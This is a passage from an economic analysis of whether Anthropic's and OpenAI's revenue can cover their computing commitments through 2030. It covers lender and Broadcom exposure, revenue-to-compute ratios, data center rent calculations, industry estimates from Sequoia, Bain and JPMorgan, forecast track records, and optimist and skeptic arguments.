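If Anthropic ran out of cash, its creditors would be next to lose money. Broadcom holds notes whose value depends on Anthropic surviving to repay them, and it would have to honor its guarantee at the same time.

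If Anthropic stopped paying the TPU loans after two years, having repaid two fifths of each tranche, it would still owe the A lenders $18 billion and the B lenders $2.7 billion. If the racks then sold for 45% of the $34.5 billion, or about $15.5 billion, Broadcom would pay the A lenders the remaining $2.5 billion, and the B lenders would lose all they were still owed. If a glut pushed the price down to 20%, Broadcom would have to pay about $11 billion. The A lenders would lose money only if Broadcom couldn't pay or the shortfall exceeded its limit.

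Google's support would cover part of the data centers' missing rent, and the owners and their lenders would bear the rest. The buildings should hold their value better than the chips, because a site with power is useful to any tenant.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose the rent they had counted on but would keep the capacity. The size of their loss would depend on whether one developer had failed or the whole industry had overestimated demand. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, OpenAI would need more computing, and the cloud companies could rent Anthropic's share to it. If businesses everywhere cut their AI budgets, no other developer would want the chips, rents would fall, and every loan that relies on those rents would become riskier at the same time.

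Holders of hyperscaler bonds are the least exposed to the loss, since hyperscalers could repay them with income from their other businesses. But the bonds could fall in price long before any company missed a payment. The Bank of England worries that investors with large losses on AI shares would sell other assets, including government bonds, to raise cash, and so spread the losses to people who had never invested in AI.

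## How much revenue the spending requires

Multiplying the price of a computing contract by the revenue each dollar of computing has to bring in gives a sales target. The target depends on a few assumptions, and changing just one of them can double it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have to sell

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments between October 2026 and the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. That averages about $106 billion a year over 4.25 years. Multiplying this average by the revenue-to-compute ratio gives the annual sales Anthropic needs.

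Revenue also has to cover costs other than computing. In the third quarter, these costs equaled about a third of Anthropic's revenue, excluding the charge for charitable donations. If they stay at a third, Anthropic breaks even when its ratio of revenue to computing costs is 1.5 and has an operating margin of 17% when the ratio is 2. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter and 1.72 in the third.

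At a ratio of 2, Anthropic needs about $213 billion of revenue a year on average, roughly three times its third-quarter pace of $68 billion.

The table uses different assumptions about how much of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls before 2031. The last row also adds $175 billion in computing payments, the upper end of an estimated $150–175 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) excludes from the stated total.

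| Assumption about payments before 2031 | Computing, $ billion a year | Revenue needed at a ratio of 1.5 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the conditional part falls before 2031, and Anthropic drops it | 56 | 84 | 112 | 168 |
| A proportional share of it does, and Anthropic drops it | 81 | 121 | 162 | 243 |
| Anthropic pays everything in the stated total | 106 | 159 | 213 | 319 |
| It also pays the full $175 billion outside the total | 147 | 221 | 295 | 442 |

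Averages don't show how revenue changes over time, so in the next table revenue starts at $68 billion a year and grows at a steady rate until the end of 2030. The computing bill stays at $451.6 billion, and other costs stay at a third of revenue.

| Revenue growth per year | Total revenue, $ billion | Revenue-to-compute ratio | Total operating result, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 289 | 0.6 | −259 |
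| 15% | 395 | 0.9 | −188 |
| 30% | 531 | 1.2 | −97 |
| 43% | 679 | 1.5 | about 0 |
| 60% | 922 | 2.0 | +163 |

Anthropic's revenue therefore needs to grow about 43% a year for the company to break even on what it has already ordered, or about 34% a year if the starting point is October's run rate of $81 billion. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026. At 30% annual growth, Anthropic would lose about $97 billion over the period, which it could cover from the roughly $200 billion it held after its share sale.

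Anthropic's finances are tightest over the next 12 months, with $70.7 billion owed by September 2027. At 60% revenue growth, it would take in about $87 billion over that year and lose around $13 billion, though the same growth rate would produce a large profit by 2030.

This calculation is weak because it treats the computing bill as fixed. A company whose sales reach $500 billion a year will need far more computing than it has ordered so far, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more than its current commitments. The 43% growth would pay for existing orders, but staying at the frontier would cost more.

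Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a Financial Times report on a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal in July. The presentation forecast about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew by the same percentage each year, OpenAI would take in about $760 billion over the five years, or 89 cents for each dollar spent on computing and infrastructure. To average $2 of revenue for each dollar of this spending, it would need $342 billion a year, about what it expects to earn in 2030 alone.

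In the presentation, OpenAI expected its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, to total minus $278 billion over the period. Because partners would finance much of the building, the spending forecast could rise between February and July while the forecast cash loss shrank from about $305 billion in May. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's actual commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Spread over the same five years, even that amount requires $300 billion of revenue a year at a revenue-to-spending ratio of 2.

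### What one data center has to earn

The same question looks different to whoever owns the building. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical data center with one gigawatt of server power costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The owner has to collect enough rent to cover the operating cost, recover the $38 billion and earn a return on it:

revenue needed per year = operating cost + building cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

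Here r is the yearly return and n is the number of years the assets last. The fraction works like a mortgage repayment. With a 10% return over five years it is 26.4%, so the owner needs $10.0 billion plus $0.9 billion, or about $10.9 billion a year.

| How long the assets last | Revenue needed per year at a 10% return |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts 3 years | $16.2 billion |
| Everything lasts 5 years | $10.9 billion |
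| Everything lasts 7 years | $8.7 billion |
| Everything lasts 10 years | $7.1 billion |
| Servers and networks last 5 years, the rest 15 | $9.1 billion |

The last row is the most realistic, since buildings and substations outlive chips. It assumes that $24 billion of the $38 billion goes on servers and networks, which fits the rates Epoch AI uses to convert upfront costs into yearly ones. Epoch AI's own estimate is lower, about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, mainly because it assumes a lower return. How fast chips depreciate is disputed, and the estimate rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

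The assumed building cost and the share of capacity in use matter about as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical building cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which would raise the five-year figure to $12.5 billion. If a fifth of the capacity went unused, the owner would have to set prices at which a full gigawatt would bring in $13.7 billion in order to collect $10.9 billion.

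A developer that rents computing capacity at $10.9 billion per gigawatt needs $16–22 billion of revenue per gigawatt to earn 1.5 to 2 times its rent. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $11 billion per gigawatt of its capacity and Anthropic's was about $6 billion, both well below that range. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its computing bill, or nearly $19 billion per gigawatt at the same rent. It reached the range within a year, mostly by selling more from each unit of capacity.

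### Estimates for the whole industry

Published estimates of the revenue that AI needs run from $600 billion to $2 trillion, and the disagreement comes mostly from the method.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published the best-known estimate of the required revenue in June 2024 as *AI's $600B Question*. He started with Nvidia's expected data center sales at the end of that year, about $150 billion annualized. He doubled that figure because chips make up about half the cost of running a data center, then doubled it again because the companies that use the chips need a gross margin of about 50%. The result, $600 billion, is the revenue that one year's chip purchases have to generate over their life.

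In its *Technology Report 2025*, the consulting firm Bain & Company expected the world to need about $500 billion of new data centers a year by 2030. It assumed that cloud companies can sustain building costs equal to about a quarter of revenue, so this spending would require $2 trillion in revenue a year. Bain found that revenue would fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all the computing they run themselves to the cloud and reinvested the savings from using AI in areas such as sales and customer support.

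In November 2025, JPMorgan analysts expected the AI industry to invest more than $5 trillion through 2030. They estimated that giving investors a 10% return on that sum would require about $650 billion in revenue a year in perpetuity, or roughly $35 a month from every iPhone user.

The rules are easier to compare when applied to the same spending, here the industry's current rate of roughly $1 trillion a year.

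| Method | Rule | Revenue needed for $1 trillion of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | Twice the cost of the data centers | $2 trillion in total, over the equipment's life |
| Bain | Four times yearly spending | $4 trillion a year while the spending continues |
| JPMorgan | About 13% of the money invested, every year | $130 billion a year, indefinitely |
| 10% return over five years, as above | 29% of the money invested, every year | $290 billion a year for five years |

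JPMorgan's figure is low because it assumes the revenue continues forever. That assumption suits a railway better than chips, which need replacing sooner, unless someone else pays for the replacements. Bain's figure is high because it assumes the cloud industry keeps building at the same rate forever and must also cover its other costs. Sequoia counts what the final customer pays, while the five-year calculation counts only the rent on the equipment. If the industry kept spending $1 trillion a year and the equipment lasted five years, owners would eventually need about $1.4 trillion a year in rent.

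Frontier developers need to earn only part of that, because they use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, such as Meta's for choosing posts and advertisements, which pay for themselves through advertising. If frontier developers pay half the rent, they need about $1.4 trillion a year in revenue at a ratio of 2.

Revenue is well short of any of these totals. The newsletter Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that the entire generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. That is about a third of the $600 billion that Cahn said was needed in 2024. Spending has risen severalfold since then, and by Cahn's method the required revenue is now $2 trillion.

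### The companies' forecasts and their record

Anthropic projected in the summer of 2026 that its revenue would reach $190–200 billion in 2028, according to *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026). Its 2026 revenue will probably be about $53 billion, so the forecast implies growth of about 90% a year. If Anthropic meets the forecast, growth of 30% a year in 2029 and 2030 would be enough to average a ratio of 2 on its existing commitments.

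Goldman Sachs analysts are much more optimistic, forecasting revenue of $685 billion in 2030, with $586 billion from businesses (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). They expect revenue to be about 1.7 times computing costs that year, which they put at nearly $400 billion, and they expect no positive free cash flow until 2030. Anthropic's signed commitments for 2028 to 2030 average less than a third of that computing cost per year, so Goldman is assuming that most of the computing behind its revenue forecast has yet to be ordered. Goldman earned fees for selling the shares it was assessing, which is a reason to give its forecast less weight than Anthropic's own.

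OpenAI's latest reported projection is $105 billion of revenue by 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) points out that nobody has defined the figure. Sales have to triple from 2026 if it is revenue for all of 2027, or double from about $50 billion if it is a run rate at the end of the year.

Older forecasts can be compared with actual revenue. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2029. In February 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic projected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027 in its most optimistic scenario.

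| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025 | $13.1 billion |
| Anthropic, best case: $34.5 billion of revenue in 2027 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Anthropic: at least $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion and $974 million |
| OpenAI: about $36 billion of revenue in 2026 | On course for about $35 billion |
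| OpenAI: run rate of at least $70 billion at the end of 2026 | About $50 billion at the end of November |
| OpenAI: about $600 billion of computing by 2030 | Raised to $856 billion five months later |

Yearly revenue has mostly met or exceeded forecasts, and Anthropic reached its best-case sales forecast more than a year early. Costs have also exceeded forecasts. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026*, notes that OpenAI had once expected to use $45 billion in cash in 2028. It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027. If its July forecast of $278 billion in cash use from 2026 through 2030 still holds, that leaves $193 billion for the last three years.

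The missed forecasts are all recent and all OpenAI's. Forecasts made when a company earned $1 billion or $4 billion are also a poor guide to one that earns $50 billion, because the early forecasts only had to predict the behavior of a few thousand enthusiastic customers.

### How fast companies of this size have grown

You and Bye write that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow faster than 100% a year. Growth usually slows as revenue approaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and large technology companies have recently grown 20–30% a year.

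Companies' annual reports show how long it took earlier giants to get from about where Anthropic is now to where it needs to be.

| Company | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $65 billion (2010) | $234 billion (2015) | 29% |
| Amazon | $74 billion (2013) | $233 billion (2018) | 26% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $75 billion (2015) | $258 billion (2021) | 23% |
| Nvidia | $61 billion (fiscal 2024) | $131 billion (fiscal 2025) | 114% |
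| Anthropic, to break even on its commitments | $68 billion (third-quarter pace) | $311 billion (end of 2030) | 43% |
| Anthropic, to average a ratio of 2 | $68 billion (third-quarter pace) | about $490 billion (end of 2030) | 59% |

Apple, Amazon and Alphabet all grew too slowly for growth like theirs to cover Anthropic's spending. Only Nvidia grew faster, by selling chips for the same AI boom, so its growth depends on whether companies like Anthropic succeed. Goldman's $685 billion would put Anthropic's revenue about level with Walmart's, which was $681 billion in the year to January 2025.

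That record is less discouraging than it would be if Anthropic had grown like Apple so far. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has just risen twelvefold in a year, so its growth can slow a great deal and still exceed 43%. If quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third quarter, annual growth would be about 130% in the first year, around 55% in the second and 36% in the third, and total revenue to the end of 2030 would be more than $1 trillion.

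The risk is a stall, as at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

### Which budgets could pay

Goldman's revenue forecast for Anthropic and OpenAI's forecast for itself add up to a little over $1 trillion in 2030. That is nearly as much as the world spent on either software or advertising in 2025. Gartner, a research firm, put software spending at about $1.2 trillion, and WPP Media put advertising at about $1.1 trillion.

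Frontier AI developers can't earn the required revenue from software and advertising alone. Capturing a fifth of the software market and a tenth of the advertising market would bring in about $350 billion and make them larger than almost any existing competitor. The other $685 billion would have to come from money that companies now spend on labor.

Workers worldwide receive about $60 trillion a year, a little over half of the world's output of about $115 trillion. The missing $685 billion in revenue is just over 1% of what workers receive. But customers who replace labor with AI expect to save money. If AI costs a fifth of the wages it replaces, developers need it to take over work worth $3.4 trillion, or nearly 6% of all paid work. If competition from open-weight models pushes the price down to a twentieth of wages, the share rises to 23%.

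revenue = total wages × share of the work AI does × AI's price as a share of the wage

Under this formula, a developer that halves its price needs its AI to do twice as much work to earn the same revenue, so cheap AI can be very good for customers and bad for developers.

Coding has accounted for most of the growth so far, but the market isn't big enough to provide the revenue AI developers need. The US employs about 1.7 million software developers, who earn a total of about $240 billion a year according to government statistics. Anthropic's annualized revenue is already a third of that, although its customers are worldwide and not all of them write code. Revenue from coding could exceed what programmers earn if cheaper software led people to order much more of it, as in the Jevons paradox. Otherwise, AI developers need similar growth from other kinds of office work.

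### What customers get for their money

Customers will keep spending more only if AI is worth more to them than it costs. Evidence that AI is worth the cost has come more slowly than the revenue.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Developers' revenue multiplied during that period, so most of the growth probably came from companies that were already benefiting from AI. The survey counts companies rather than the amounts they gain, so it would miss a bank that saved ten times as much as the year before.

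*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, describes a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A developer that charges by the token is paid for the activity, while its customer earns money from the releases. A company that pays for nearly three times as much code but ships only 30% more software will eventually question the extra spending. Much of the work may be waiting for human review, in which case releases will catch up as companies reorganize. Or the extra code may not have been worth much.

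Furman (2026), an economist at Harvard, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Those figures reflect the industry's spending and don't show whether its customers benefit. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

It is too early for AI's productivity gains to be large. If half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate of $131 billion comes from the US, US customers are spending about 0.2% of GDP on their products. Benefits two or three times that size would be hard to detect in national statistics. At $1 trillion of revenue, the US half would be about 1.6% of GDP, and benefits large enough to justify that spending would add at least 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth over four years. That would be noticeable, since productivity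 usually grows by 1–2% a year.

The strongest evidence for future value comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in areas such as design and data analysis, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026.

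This could matter more than the profit surveys. Suppose, for example, that a client can hire a freelancer for $600, or let an AI try first and spend $60 checking the result. If the AI fails, the client then hires the freelancer.

| AI's success rate | Expected saving on the freelancer | Most the client would pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | $15 | nothing |
| 21% (Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) | $126 | $66 |
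| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $248 | $188 |

At a 2.5% success rate, the AI was useless to this client even for free. At 21% it was worth buying, and doubling that rate nearly tripled what a developer could charge. Small improvements earn nothing until the AI is good enough to be worth buying, and then they open a new market, which is roughly what happened with coding agents at the end of 2025. But most office work lacks the clear brief and finished product of a freelance project, and the client in the example still hires the freelancer most of the time.

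### Where optimists and skeptics part

Amodei, Altman and Goldman's analysts hold the optimistic view. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions of dollars by 2030. The optimists argue first that the growth required is low compared with recent growth. Anthropic can pay for everything it has ordered by growing 43% a year, and it grew twelvefold in the previous year. Revenue has passed the companies' own best cases. The wages for work that AI might do come to tens of trillions of dollars. In 13 months, models went from doing almost none of a sample of freelance work to doing two fifths of it. AI now speeds up the research that produces the next model. Anthropic has also used less than a seventh of the $141 billion it has raised, so it can survive a bad year or two.

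You and Bye think that if OpenAI and Anthropic pass $300 billion in combined annual revenue and progress then stops in August 2027, AI will still eventually be a trillion-dollar industry. They are more cautious about extending the trend, because if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the world economy in about six years. Growth therefore has to slow unless AI transforms the economy first.

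Zitron and the research firm New Constructs are skeptical. New Constructs called Anthropic's the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026" and valued the company at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of what the share sale implied. The skeptics argue that a boom in one trade, programming, produced nearly all of the growth, and that a small group of heavily funded technology companies paid for it. Those customers can cancel, but Anthropic is bound by contracts with its suppliers. Anthropic's growth slowed despite new models released in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's stalled after a disappointing release. Most companies still see no effect from AI on their profits, and programmers produce far more code without shipping much more software. After each price cut, developers need to sell more to keep their revenue the same.

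Skeptics also object to the 43%. Anthropic's commitments cover only what it has ordered so far. It will have to order more to keep its customers, so the revenue it needs rises with the revenue it earns. David Merkel, an investor at Aleph Investments whom Wang quotes, asks whether AI "really produce[s] so much additional productivity". Williams warns that Anthropic could struggle to honor its commitments if demand for Claude Code is saturated.

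Both sides can agree that Anthropic sells tokens for more than they cost, that chips last about five years and that prices will keep falling. Changing any of those assumptions within a reasonable range changes the required revenue by a factor of about two. The growth rate of Anthropic's revenue matters more. At 15% a year, its annualized revenue would be about $120 billion at the end of 2030, and at 60% it would be about $500 billion.

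They disagree about whether each new generation of models will open kinds of paid work that the previous one couldn't do. If it does, the coding boom was the first of several and growth of 43% is modest. If coding turns out to be unusually well suited to AI, because software can test its own results and programmers like new tools, revenue will follow a single S-curve on which growth is already slowing. Customer service is the nearest test, but if it runs on cheap models, as Ramp's economist expects, AI could spread to a new kind of work and still bring developers little money.
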